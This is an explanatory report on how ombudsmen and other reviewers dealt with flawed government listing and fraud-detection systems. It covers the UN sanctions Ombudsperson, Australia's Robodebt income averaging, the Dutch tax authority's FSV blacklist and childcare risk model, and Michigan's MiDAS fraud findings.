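A traveller who complains about the US watchlist gets a review by the agencies that put them on it. An ombudsman, an independent official who investigates how an authority has treated individuals, may do better because they can read evidence that the affected person may not see. Whether they do better depends on what happens when the authority withholds evidence or rejects their advice.

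The UN official who reviews terrorism sanctions can get a name removed from the list even when most governments on the responsible committee object. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman had no such power in 2017, when the office investigated Robodebt, a scheme for recovering welfare debts. The office relied heavily on what government departments told it and did not call the scheme's central calculation unlawful. Robodebt ran for another two and a half years. Neither system used machine learning, because governments choose the names on the UN list and Robodebt applied a fixed rule.

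### Kadi and the creation of the UN office

The UN Security Council's list began in 1999 with sanctions against the Taliban and now covers people and organisations linked to al-Qaida and Islamic State (ISIL). Governments must freeze their assets, stop them from crossing borders and block arms sales to them. Usually a government proposes a name, and a committee of the Council's 15 members decides by consensus. The committee publishes the names with a short summary of the reasons, so people can find out that they are on the list, but intelligence services keep most of the evidence.

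In the early years, anyone who wanted to get off the UN sanctions list needed a government to take up their case. From 2006 they could write to a UN office, but it only passed requests on to governments. Any one of the 15 committee members could block a removal.

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was added to the UN list in October 2001. The European Union froze his assets under a regulation that copied the list. He challenged the regulation, and in 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled it as far as it applied to him. The judges accepted that they could not review the Security Council's decisions, but held that EU laws carrying them out must respect fundamental rights. The EU had not told Kadi what the evidence against him was or given him a chance to answer it. The court gave the EU three months to correct this. The European Commission sent Kadi the UN's summary of reasons, considered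 his reply and kept his assets frozen.

The ruling was a problem for the whole list because, if European courts kept striking down asset freezes, EU governments would have to disobey either their courts or the Security Council. In December 2009 the Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson. The Ombudsperson could only collect information and set out the arguments, and all 15 members still had to agree to remove a name.

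In September 2010 a lower EU court annulled the second freeze on Kadi and said that the new office was no substitute for effective judicial review. The following June the Security Council reversed the voting rule for cases in which the Ombudsperson recommends removal. The committee took Kadi off the list in October 2012, 11 years after adding him, when the Ombudsperson had reviewed his case. In 2013 the Court of Justice dismissed the last appeals, finding that the EU authorities had produced no evidence for the allegations he denied.

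### How a petition works

A petition for removal from the UN sanctions list needs no lawyer and no set format, according to the United Nations' *For Future Petitioners*. The committee removed Lionel Dumont from the list in February 2025, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025).

| Step | What happens | Dumont's case |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The Ombudsperson accepts the petition and sends it to the committee | 28 December 2023 |
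| Information gathering | The Ombudsperson asks the government that proposed the name, the petitioner's home country and others for information and supporting evidence | Ended 28 June 2024 |
| Dialogue | The Ombudsperson puts questions to the petitioner, preferably in person, and hears the answers | Up to 28 October 2024 |
| Report | The Ombudsperson sends the committee a full report with a recommendation, and later presents it | Sent 28 October, presented 23 December 2024 |
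| Decision | The name stays or comes off | 21 February 2025 |
| Notice | The petitioner receives the report, with security-sensitive parts blacked out | 19 March 2025 |

The Ombudsperson asks whether there is enough information today to provide a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. This standard is far lower than the standard of proof for a criminal conviction.

The name stays on the list if the Ombudsperson recommends keeping it. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree to keep them. A government that wants to keep someone on the list must therefore persuade the 14 other members, whereas before it could block a removal alone. Any member can also have the question referred to the full Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto, and the sanctions continue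 while the Council considers it. No government appears to have used either override in the rule's first decade.

Dumont came off the list exactly 60 days after the Ombudsperson presented the report. In three recent refusals, the committee decided on the day of the presentation.

### Secret evidence and who loses when a government stays silent

The Ombudsperson cannot force a government to hand over anything. The office negotiates arrangements with governments in advance on how it will handle classified material and how much of it can appear in a report. By March 2025 it had 22 of these arrangements, plus one for a single case. A government with an arrangement can still withhold a particular file, and the Ombudsperson must follow whatever confidentiality rules that government sets. A petitioner may therefore have to answer an allegation without seeing the evidence for it.

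Many governments share little with the UN Ombudsperson. In two cases that ended between April and September 2024, seven governments did not reply at all, according to the *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024). The governments that had proposed the names in the cases then under review did reply, but some sent detailed information and others sent only their opinion.

The process still works because a government that withholds its evidence usually makes removal from the list more likely, which gives it a reason to cooperate. Once a petitioner has given an explanation, governments that want to keep the listing have to provide information to counter it. The Ombudsperson can't give weight to a secret file that the office hasn't seen.

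This means a person might come off the list despite sound evidence against them, if a government received that evidence from a foreign intelligence service and has no permission to pass it on. Outsiders cannot tell how often such cases are missed.

The office is also short of money and independence. Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia who was then Ombudsperson, had to cancel interviews with a petitioner and a character witness because the UN could not pay for the trip. The committee allowed two extra months, and the trip went ahead once funds became available. Slow translation delayed other cases. Malanjum's consultant's contract depended on budget approval. The Secretary-General had reappointed him until February 2027, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024), but he resigned in March 2025, effective that October.

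### What the totals say about the list

By 28 March 2025 the office had accepted 112 petitions. The committee had decided 105 of them after a full review, granting 72 (69%) and refusing 33. The granted petitions took 67 people and 28 organisations off the list, along with one organisation that was already on it under another name. The committee removed four more people before the Ombudsperson had finished reviewing their cases. Another removal through the office followed in June 2025.

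The success rate has fallen. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2018) had counted 57 removals and 17 refusals by August 2018, or 77% success. Subtracting those figures from the 2025 totals leaves 15 removals and 16 refusals since then, or 48%. Perhaps the people with the weakest evidence against them petitioned early, or governments now back their listing proposals with better evidence. Thirty-one cases are too few to draw firm conclusions from, and the reports that might explain the change are confidential.

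As with removals from the US watchlist, neither rate describes the whole list, which holds about 250 people and 90 organisations. The office accepted no new petitions in the six months to September 2024 and one in the next six months. Malanjum thought one reason for so few petitions might be that people on the list did not know the office existed. They may also not hear that their names have been published. He urged governments to tell them that they were listed and that they could petition.

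The totals also mix outdated listings with mistaken ones, as the US removal figures do. The Ombudsperson looks at the information available now and makes no assumption about what the committee knew when it listed the person. The totals therefore count someone who left a group years ago the same way as someone whom the information never linked to al-Qaida or ISIL.

Malanjum suggested publishing redacted reports on people removed from the list, but worried that governments would share less information if they expected publication. A yearly count of the reasons for removal, without names, would carry less risk. It would also be more useful than the 69% for judging the list's accuracy, because it would separate listings that were wrong from the start from those that had become outdated.

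### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, pays benefits every two weeks, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office records what employers paid each person over the year. Robodebt compared this annual figure with the income the person had declared to Centrelink. If the annual figure was higher, the person received a letter asking them to explain the difference, sometimes for work they had done years before. If they did not reply, or could not find old payslips, the system could divide the annual income evenly over the fortnights and recalculate their benefits from the average.

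Suppose the full benefit is $500 a fortnight. A person can earn $100 without losing any of it, and then loses 50 cents for every further dollar. (This rule and the people below are invented.) Someone who earns y dollars in a fortnight then loses:

reduction = 0.5 × (y − 100), but never less than $0 or more than $500

Alex has no job for 13 fortnights and receives the full benefit, $6,500 in total. Alex then finds work at $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming for the other 13. Every payment was correct. But the system averages Alex's annual income of $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would fall by $450, so the system calculates that Alex was overpaid by $450 in each of the 13 fortnights without work and owes $5,850.

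| Person | What happened | True debt | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | Earned nothing for 13 fortnights on benefits, then $2,000 a fortnight for 13 off benefits | $0 | $5,850 |
| Billie | Earned $1,000 every fortnight, declared it all and claimed all year | $0 | $0 |
| Casey | Claimed all year, earned $200 in 13 fortnights and nothing in the others, declared none of it | $650 | $0 |

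Averaging works for Billie, whose income was the same every fortnight, but fails for Alex because it moves income from months of work into months of unemployment. Casey was overpaid by $50 in each of the 13 working fortnights, but averaging misses this debt because Casey's average income is $100 a fortnight, the most anyone can earn before their benefit is reduced. The method therefore produces false debts and misses real ones. People with casual or seasonal jobs, who are common among benefit claimants, are most at risk of a false debt.

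Robodebt recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*. Some of that money did not come from averaging, and some averaged debts were at least partly real. But averaging cannot establish whether a debt is real, and the scheme left it to the affected person to show whether theirs was.

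### The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation

Many people complained this time, since anyone who receives a debt notice can see that something has happened. The number of complaints led the office to open an investigation on its own initiative on 10 January 2017, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). The office asked the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, for documents including legal advice.

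The Ombudsman's report, published that April, criticised unclear letters and poor help for people who received them, and recommended improvements. The department admitted that it had not modelled how often averaging would overstate a debt. The Ombudsman still accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the department had when it made its decisions. Alex's $5,850 would pass that test, because the department had only the annual total.

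The office could have checked the debt amounts without deciding whether averaging was lawful. It could have recalculated a random sample of 400 averaged debts from payslips or bank records to estimate the share of false debts to within about five percentage points. Some people would have lost their records, but employers and banks might have supplied copies.

Louise Macleod, a senior assistant ombudsman, told the later inquiry that her team was worried about averaging but that she could not persuade Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, to say so in the final report. A draft had raised questions about legality, but the published version left them out. The Canberra Times' *Department misled independent watchdog on robodebt* describes how upset Macleod was to learn in 2023 what officials had kept from her. Glenn said he too had doubts about the department's legal position and should have referred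 the question to a tribunal, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023).

Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, had already ruled in an individual case in March 2017 that averaging alone could not establish that someone owed a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with averaged debts could not learn of the ruling. The department could therefore continue the scheme while losing individual cases.

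It took lawsuits to end Robodebt. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which removed the reason for a ruling, much as the US government had taken Fikre off the No Fly List. Deanna Amato brought the next test case. The department had told her she owed about $2,750, but after she sued, it calculated the correct figure as $1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded that averaging had not given it a lawful basis for her debt, and it stopped relying on averaging alone.

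### What the departments had withheld

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel documents and question witnesses under oath, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. It found that officials had misled the Ombudsman. In 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, had advised that averaging might not be lawful. The department left out that advice when the Ombudsman asked for documents.

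The Royal Commission also blamed the Ombudsman's office, saying that its 2017 report had given Robodebt a "veneer of legitimacy" and that Glenn should have obtained or recommended outside legal advice, according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. This criticism seems fair. The withheld advice would have made the problem much harder to avoid, but even without it the office had enough doubts to say publicly that the scheme's legality was unresolved. The Commission judged that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, as the Australian Government's *Government Response* acknowledges.

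The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) then examined how far officials had acted deliberately. Nine years after the Ombudsman's report, the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concluded that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of the Department of Social Services at the time, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman or attempted to. She had omitted the 2014 advice from the reply to the Ombudsman's first request. In reply to a second request, she had made statements she knew were misleading, including one about what happened after her department raised concerns in early 2015. The NACC classed this as corrupt conduct but did not refer her for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

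### What an ombudsman needs

Parliament changed the Ombudsman's powers in response to the Royal Commission, with effect from 15 February 2025.

| | UN Ombudsperson | Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017 | Commonwealth Ombudsman since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the office see the file? | Only what governments agree to share | It could compel documents, but began by asking for them | It also has wider access to agency records, and officials have a duty to help |
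| Can it start an inquiry without a complaint? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What if the authority rejects its advice? | A removal goes ahead unless all 15 members object or one refers it to the Security Council | The Ombudsman can report to the prime minister and Parliament | No change |

The 2025 law requires agency heads to ensure that staff use their "best endeavours" to assist, as Mark Dreyfus, then attorney-general, told Parliament. It also creates an offence for failing to give investigators reasonable facilities, according to The Lawyer Magazine's *Federal government strengthens accountability measures after Robodebt inquiry*. The wider access to records is probably the most useful change. The Ombudsman already had a legal power in 2017 to demand documents, including legal advice, but an investigator who doesn't know that a memo exists can't ask for it by name, and might find it by searching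 the department's records. A duty to help is weaker protection against an official who has decided to mislead investigators, particularly if it takes nine years to prove that the official misled them.

Australia's Ombudsman could examine Robodebt as a whole, instead of correcting one debt at a time, because it had the power to start an inquiry without a complaint. That power matters even more when a system is secret and nobody complains. The Dutch National Ombudsman also has it, but the UN Ombudsperson does not, and so could not take a random sample of the names on the sanctions list.

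Advice is much weaker when an authority can ignore it, even when it comes from the UN office. Malanjum's recommendations to remove a name took effect by default, but no deadline or voting rule applied when he asked the committee to consider updating its published reasons for keeping someone on the list after his review had examined those reasons afresh. He made this request three times and was still discussing it in March 2025.

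One argument against giving ombudsmen the final say is that they usually work informally, without the hearings and appeals that a court provides. Another is that agencies might treat them as opponents if their findings were binding. The UN rule partly avoids these problems because governments can still overrule the Ombudsperson if they all agree or if one of them takes the matter to the Council. A welfare ombudsman could have a similar power. If the office found that a calculation was probably unlawful, the department would have 60 days to stop using it or ask a court to rule. However, a mistaken finding could delay correct payments or the recovery of real debts.

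Such a rule would not have helped in 2017, because the Ombudsman never made the finding. A simpler rule requiring every ombudsman's report to list the legal questions it had left open might have helped. Readers in April 2017 would then have known that the office had not established whether averaging was lawful.

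## The Dutch tax authority's secret fraud blacklist

From November 2013 to February 2020, the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, used an internal register of suspected fraudsters called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), or Fraud Signalling Facility. Officials kept the register and searched it by hand. The authority sent no notice to the people listed, whereas people caught up in Robodebt received a debt notice and could complain about it.

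The tax authority also used a machine-learning model to select childcare benefit claims for checking. That model belongs to a separate and better-known scandal, in which officials wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. Some of those parents were also in the register (DutchNews.nl, 2022), but 87% of its entries concerned taxes and only 10% concerned benefits of any kind. Parents' complaints exposed the first part of the childcare scandal, but hardly anyone could complain about the register, and the public learned of it only when journalists obtained an internal document.

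### Who was in the register

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, obtained a copy of the database for its investigation. In *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021), it counted 542,284 entries on at least 244,273 people and about 30,000 business owners. Of those listed, 1,023 were still under 18 in June 2021, more than a year after the register closed.

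Staff in the divisions for individuals, small businesses and benefits could all add names.

| Type of entry | Number | Typical ground |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud in a return or claim | 386,475 | Fixed selection rules had picked it out, for instance because of odd deductions |
| Projects and other | 63,340 | Often a police report, such as the discovery of a cannabis farm |
| Tips | 46,734 | A member of the public or another agency had reported a suspicion |
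| Information requests | 45,735 | Another public body had asked for the person's tax data |

Many of these grounds were weak. Until early 2018, staff uploaded in bulk every income tax return that the selection rules had picked out. The two tax divisions entered nearly every tip they received but investigated only some of them, so according to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*, a report from an angry neighbour or a jealous ex could be enough to get someone listed. The benefits division entered only about 10% of the messages it received. An information request might mean only that a municipality was checking whether a welfare claimant met the rules. The tax authority reasoned that people other agencies asked about often deserved a closer look from it too.

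When an official entered a name, the screen showed how many entries that person already had. According to an internal privacy assessment, one entry was not supposed to matter, while two could be a reason to investigate. Someone could therefore look more suspicious because two agencies had asked about them, even if no one had found any wrongdoing. The register also held about 1,500 victims of fraud, and some of the attached court judgments were acquittals.

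Names were rarely removed from the register. The tax divisions generally did not record how investigations ended, so a person whom investigators had cleared could remain listed as a suspect. In September 2019, officials told the responsible state secretary (a junior minister) that they had little or no idea what share of reports led to a fine or prosecution, and so could not tell whether the reports were useful. The tax authority therefore did not know its rate of false flags, even for the cases it had investigated.

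### What a listing could do

Staff across the organisation could look people up in the register, including criminal investigators, data analysts and, until May 2019, debt collectors. A clerk at a public counter could check whether someone was listed. Staff could also export entries to spreadsheets, which colleagues without access to the register could read. One employee told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that an export could hold 20,000 to 30,000 entries before the system failed. The tax authority did not log who viewed, changed or exported which entries.

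Three models for spotting risky VAT returns counted being on the blacklist as a sign of risk. Being listed could also bring closer scrutiny of a person's tax returns or cost them money. Most people on the list did not know they were on it, even when the tax authority sent them questions because of it.

Debt is the clearest example. A Dutch person with unmanageable debts can ask all creditors to accept affordable payments over a fixed period and write off the rest. If the tax authority is a creditor and refuses, the plan may never start. Benefits staff consulted the register when deciding whether someone could have a personal payment plan, and debt collectors searched it for leads. The government later acknowledged that the tax authority had wrongly refused about 7,700 requests for debt arrangements between January 2012 and March 2021. That period begins before the register opened and ends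 after it closed, so FSV cannot account for all of these refusals. But a listed debtor who was refused could not know whether an old tip had contributed.

### The childcare benefits model

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and must repay it if they turn out not to qualify. For years the tax authority applied this rule so strictly that a parent who had misstated €100 might have to repay €10,000. The highest administrative court ended the practice in October 2019.

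From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to help decide whose claims to check. The model was trained on past claims that staff had judged correct or incorrect, and it gave each new claim or change a risk score. The highest-scoring claims went for manual review to officials who did not see why a claim had scored high. A reviewer who knows only that a claim scored high can easily go looking for faults, and under the strict repayment rule even a missing signature could be expensive for the claimant.

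The model used income as an input, and low earners were more likely to face a check. From March 2016 to October 2018, it also used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The data protection authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and two other misuses of nationality data. One of those was keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which press reports often confuse with the model's input.

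The register was less closely connected with nationality. It had no nationality field, but officials had typed a nationality into the notes of 2,034 entries, or about 0.4%. The tax authority used the register when it first filled the benefits model with data in 2013. If untested suspicions served as examples of fraud, the model may have learned to reproduce them. The selective-labels problem also applies here, since the model could learn only from claims that someone had checked.

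It is hard to establish how many false flags the model itself produced. The damage depended on the reviewers and the repayment rule as much as on the score. Officials also stopped benefits for whole groups of parents whom the model had not selected, including in the first case to become public.

### What the ombudsman found in 2017

In September 2014 the tax authority stopped the childcare benefit of about 232 families. It confirmed in *Uw rapport “Geen powerplay maar fair play”* (Belastingdienst, 2017) that they all used the same childminding agency. A team that pursued intermediaries suspected of helping people commit fraud had targeted the agency. Officials stopped the payments before establishing whether each family was entitled to them. Some parents had to give up their jobs and others ended up in debt counselling.

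These families could see that the money had stopped, and they complained. The National Ombudsman investigated and recommended apologies and compensation. *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("no power play but fair play"; van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017) described the treatment of the 232 families as disproportionately harsh. Within a month, officials had prepared a note to the state secretary on the legal consequences of an apology (Ministerie van Financiën, *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang*, 2017). The government told parliament that the approach had suited the political climate of 2013 and 2014, and that in hindsight it had caused individual parents some trouble.

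The ombudsman had found a real injustice, but most of the scandal was still hidden. Complaints from one agency's customers could reveal how officials had treated them, but no parent could see that other agencies' customers had suffered the same, that a model was scoring claims, or that nationality was one of its inputs. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, more than 170 times the number of families in the 2017 report. The criteria for compensation were generous, so not all of these parents were necessarily falsely accused.

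In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the tax authority's benefits division, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly towards the 232 families and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and parliament did not receive the memo until October 2020.

The rest came out because reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws kept pursuing the story from 2018, together with the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten. In July 2020 the data protection authority reported on the use of nationality. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that December that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021.

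### How the register came to light

The first warnings about FSV came from inside the tax authority, not from a trail of complaints. In April 2018 a quick privacy check found problems with the register's security, how long it kept data and the purposes it served. In May 2019 the tax authority tried to restrict access, but only by changing the internal link. A full privacy assessment in November 2019 found that FSV broke the law and that the risks to the people in it were serious enough to justify replacing it. In the meantime, the assessors wanted the tax authority to delete old entries, withdraw access rights and switch off the export function.

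The register was still running in early February 2020, when journalists asked the finance ministry about it. The tax authority switched it off on 27 February, and over the next two days RTL and *Trouw* published the assessment. Officials had known of serious problems for 22 months, but acted less than four weeks after reporters started asking. The planned replacement might have ended the register anyway, but nothing suggests that the people in it would have heard about it.

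The data protection authority announced an investigation within days. In April 2022 it fined the finance minister €3.7 million, its highest fine at the time, for six violations, according to the Associated Press's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The largest part, €1 million, was for running the register without a legal basis, and €750,000 was for wrong and outdated information, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*. None of the money went to the people in the register. The minister did not dispute the facts or the violations.

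### Telling 200,000 people afterwards

In January 2021 parliament demanded that the government tell everyone in the register that they were on it, and the government agreed. By June about 200,000 people had received a letter. These first letters did not give a reason for the listing. After a second motion in parliament, the tax authority began preparing letters that did.

By April 2022, about 100,000 of the 200,000 people had learned why they were listed, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022). For many of the others, the tax authority could no longer determine the reason. Around 100,000 entries had come from older systems without a traceable origin, and in newer ones an official had sometimes given the source as "other". The tax authority had to tell these people by letter that it had suspected them of something but did not know what. The last letters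 in this round arrived in March 2023.

Such a letter does little to help someone contest an accusation, but it does help them connect the register with something that happened to them years earlier, such as a refused payment plan. The tax authority also opened a contact point for people who thought a listing had harmed them.

The government also hired the accountancy firm PwC to study how being listed had affected people. PwC (2021) covered benefit claimants, and PwC's *Onderzoek effecten FSV Particulieren* (2021) covered individual taxpayers. Across these two studies and a later one on businesses, the researchers spent 11 months reconstructing 1,380 files from more than 30 computer systems. They found that a listing had harmed some people without justification. The tax authority found the same kinds of harm when it examined the cases of people who had come forward. So once people had been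 notified, their complaints revealed much the same problems as an expensive search of the files.

The government decided to compensate only people whom the listing had actually affected. It planned to send letters telling about 220,000 people, roughly four in five of those listed, that the tax authority had found no consequences for them or only ones it could justify. That may be right for most of them, since many entries were probably never read. But the tax authority had kept no log of who looked at the register, and staff had passed some information to other organisations, so it could not rule out harm that its own files did not show.

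Compensation for refused debt arrangements has been slow. The lower house passed a law for it in May 2025, four years after the last of the wrongful refusals. For people still in debt, the tax authority now pays the instalments they owe their creditors. The deadline for applying passed on 1 July 2026 with many people still waiting, partly because the tax authority made decisions late, according to the government's *Stand-van-zakenbrief Bijlage 1* (2026). The government wants to extend the deadline to July 2028 and is reassessing another 2,250 files.

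### The files nobody searched

People who ask the tax authority what data it holds on them still cannot be sure that the answer is complete. In April 2026 the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2026) disclosed that the tax authority had a sealed digital archive, the "data vault", which it had not searched for the parliamentary inquiries or for questions about FSV. Officials had set it up in 2019 to lock away data that they were supposed to sort or destroy later. The government first said the archive held at least 64 million files and now puts the number at about 25 million.

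The two responsible state secretaries had received a written note about the vault in July 2025, nine months before they told parliament. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's letter *Datakluis* (2026), outside auditors found that employees had repeatedly asked whether searches for the latest parliamentary inquiry covered the vault, but found no record of an answer. Sandra Palmen, one of the two ministers who signed the letter, had earlier written a memo that took three and a half years to reach parliament.

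In 2021, two citizens asked whether they were on any of the tax authority's blacklists. The finance minister replied that they were not in FSV and that he could not check similar systems. On 30 September 2026, the country's highest administrative court ruled that the minister's statement that he had found nothing was not credible on its own, because so many files had not been searched (Raad van State, *Minister van Financiën moet nieuw besluit nemen op AVG-verzoek*, 2026). The minister must now search the vault and every other system in which the tax authority has recorded signs of possible fraud. The ministry had already stopped giving final answers to requests that might involve the vault, and it is setting up an outside commission to oversee the work.

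Parents in the childcare scandal have a similar complaint. In November 2019 the state secretary promised them their files within a month. An opposition speaker in the Tweede Kamer's *Toeslagenouders die benadeeld worden omdat hun dossiers niet worden verstrekt* (2026) counted 2,304 days since that promise, and parents were still asking for their files. Their compensation scheme is nearing its end, and politicians now also ask whether it overpaid some people, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026).

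The tax authority still uses selection tools to choose returns for manual review. In August 2025 the data protection authority reported that more than half of these tools used selection criteria that were based on general experience or lacked proper documentation, and that nobody regularly checked whether the tools discriminated. The tax authority aims to test 40 of the tools in 2026 and the rest by the end of 2027. None of the tests finished by September 2026 had led to a change. The data protection authority is rechecking every test completed this year. This matters because taxpayers cannot see why a tool picked their return.

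### Does disclosure help fraudsters?

Officials, including those at Sweden's benefits agency, often defend secrecy about fraud controls by saying that disclosure helps fraudsters. This is a good argument for keeping selection rules secret, because a taxpayer who knows that study costs above a certain amount trigger a check can claim slightly less. It also makes sense not to warn someone during an investigation.

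Much of what FSV held fits neither case. Telling people that the register existed would not have revealed any selection rule, and the tax authority had no investigation to protect where it had never opened one or had closed it years before. Some entries dated from 2000. The tax authority could have told people once it had finished with their case, or after a fixed time if it had done nothing. The strongest objection is that a person who hears about a tip may guess who sent it. That is a reason to withhold some details of some entries, but it does not apply to the majority, which came from selection rules.

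The secrecy also did a poor job of keeping fraudsters from learning whether they were on the register. A fraudster with a friend at the tax office could have found out without any log recording the search, while an innocent person without such a friend could not. By 2019 the tax authority could not say how much fraud the register had helped it catch, so it could not weigh that benefit against the harm.

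The 200,000 letters are a weak test of the argument because they described a register that had already closed and disclosed no rules still in use. Even if fraud did not increase afterwards, telling people about current entries might carry a risk.

With the register closed, the tax authority almost stopped using tips and other fraud signals after 2020, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens noted in later advice on how to handle them lawfully. The tax authority has probably missed some real fraud as a result. This happened because the register was unlawful, not because the people in it found out. If they had known in 2014, some would have demanded corrections or gone to court, and the tax authority might have had to build a lawful version years earlier.

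## US unemployment insurance: false fraud findings and the sampling of denials

The Dutch tax authority did not know how often its suspicions were wrong, partly because it rarely recorded how investigations ended. In the United States, a federal programme estimates how often states wrongly refuse unemployment benefits by checking a random sample of refusals every week, whether or not anyone appeals. The programme was already running in 2013, when Michigan introduced a computer system that made tens of thousands of fraud findings the state later reversed. Complaints, lawsuits and reporters exposed that system, which raises the question of why the random samples did not.

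### How MiDAS inferred fraud

US states run unemployment insurance under federal rules and pay benefits by the week. In October 2013 Michigan's agency replaced a 30-year-old computer system with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which cost $47 million. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman 2026), a law review article on fraud detection in welfare, reports that the agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly the whole fraud investigation unit. MiDAS applied fixed rules and did not use machine learning.

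MiDAS searched up to six years of claims for discrepancies between what people had reported and other records. Some discrepancies came from faulty data, because the agency had not transferred all its old records correctly and MiDAS did not take account of recent paper documents. Others arose because MiDAS averaged quarterly wages over weeks, a mistake similar to Robodebt's averaging of annual income over fortnights.

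A discrepancy is fraud only if the person meant to deceive. MiDAS inferred intent from a questionnaire, using logic trees, which are chains of if-then rules. It made a finding of fraud if the person failed to return the questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers, according to the 2023 appeals court ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (FindLaw). In about two-thirds of the cases that the state later reviewed, no staff member had looked at the evidence before the system made its finding.

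People accused of fraud had to repay the overpayment plus a penalty of up to 400% of it, so a person accused of fraudulently taking $2,000 could owe $10,000. Many people faced penalties of $10,000 to $50,000. The state collected by seizing tax refunds and part of people's wages.

### Why people missed the notices

MiDAS posted the questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Someone who had found work years earlier had no reason to log in, and the agency reportedly did not email, write or phone about the message. After ten days, the system treated the lack of a reply as evidence of fraud. The agency then sent a letter demanding repayment, often to an old address, and sometimes sent none. People had 30 days to appeal, but most learned of the finding only after the deadline. The agency also left more than 90% of phone calls unanswered.

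Gilman takes most of these details from a 2019 ruling, in which the court had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true. Later evidence was more favourable to the state. By 2023 only four plaintiffs remained in that case, and the agency had sent each of them a questionnaire and two notices that named the employer and the period in question and explained how to appeal. A lower court had found the notices clear enough but the questionnaires too vague about what the person had supposedly done. State auditors also said in April 2016 that the agency needed to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

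Many people first learned something was wrong when a tax refund did not arrive or their paycheck shrank. They could trace the loss to the agency, but by then their ordinary right to appeal had expired.

### Who noticed

Legal aid offices were among the first to see a pattern, because many shocked people called them soon after the launch. One of them, the Sugar Law Center, received hundreds of calls about fraud findings and sued the agency in federal court in 2015. The administrative judges who heard appeals also saw many cases, and one wrote that the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". According to Gilman, agency managers complained about such criticism to a senior official at the hearings office, who pressured the judges.

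The agency could have spotted the problem in its own accounts without hearing from anyone. Suspected fraud rose fivefold in a single year, and annual penalty collections went from $3 million to $69 million. Michigan's unemployed could have suddenly become far more dishonest, the new system could have been catching fraud that the old one missed, or it could have been finding fraud where there was none. Its managers presumably believed it was catching more fraud. Nobody at the agency had a financial reason to question the increase. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the fund that received the penalties grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that legislators took $10 million of it to help balance the state budget.

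The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to an auditor's graph cited in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). That August, under pressure from the lawsuit, the federal government and the press, the agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone, but it was slower to reopen old ones. The governor's office said that state law did not allow reviews of cases more than a year old. The US Department of Labor replied that this limit did not apply where the state had broken federal rules, according to Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman quoted by Michigan Public (2016). Levin pressed for the review that produced the 93% figure, and said local television reporters had "helped to unearth" the failure, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016).

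### What the 93 percent covers

By December 2016 the agency had reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made alone. It upheld 1,462 and reversed 20,965, or 93%, according to the Associated Press (2017). The agency conducted this review itself, though a court later attributed it to the state's Auditor General and others have repeated the mistake.

The figure is often quoted as the error rate of the whole system. The agency later reviewed the rest of the findings that nobody had appealed, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives lower final totals.

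| Fraud findings | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer only, first batch (December 2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer only, all (August 2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then handled by staff | 22,589 | 44% |

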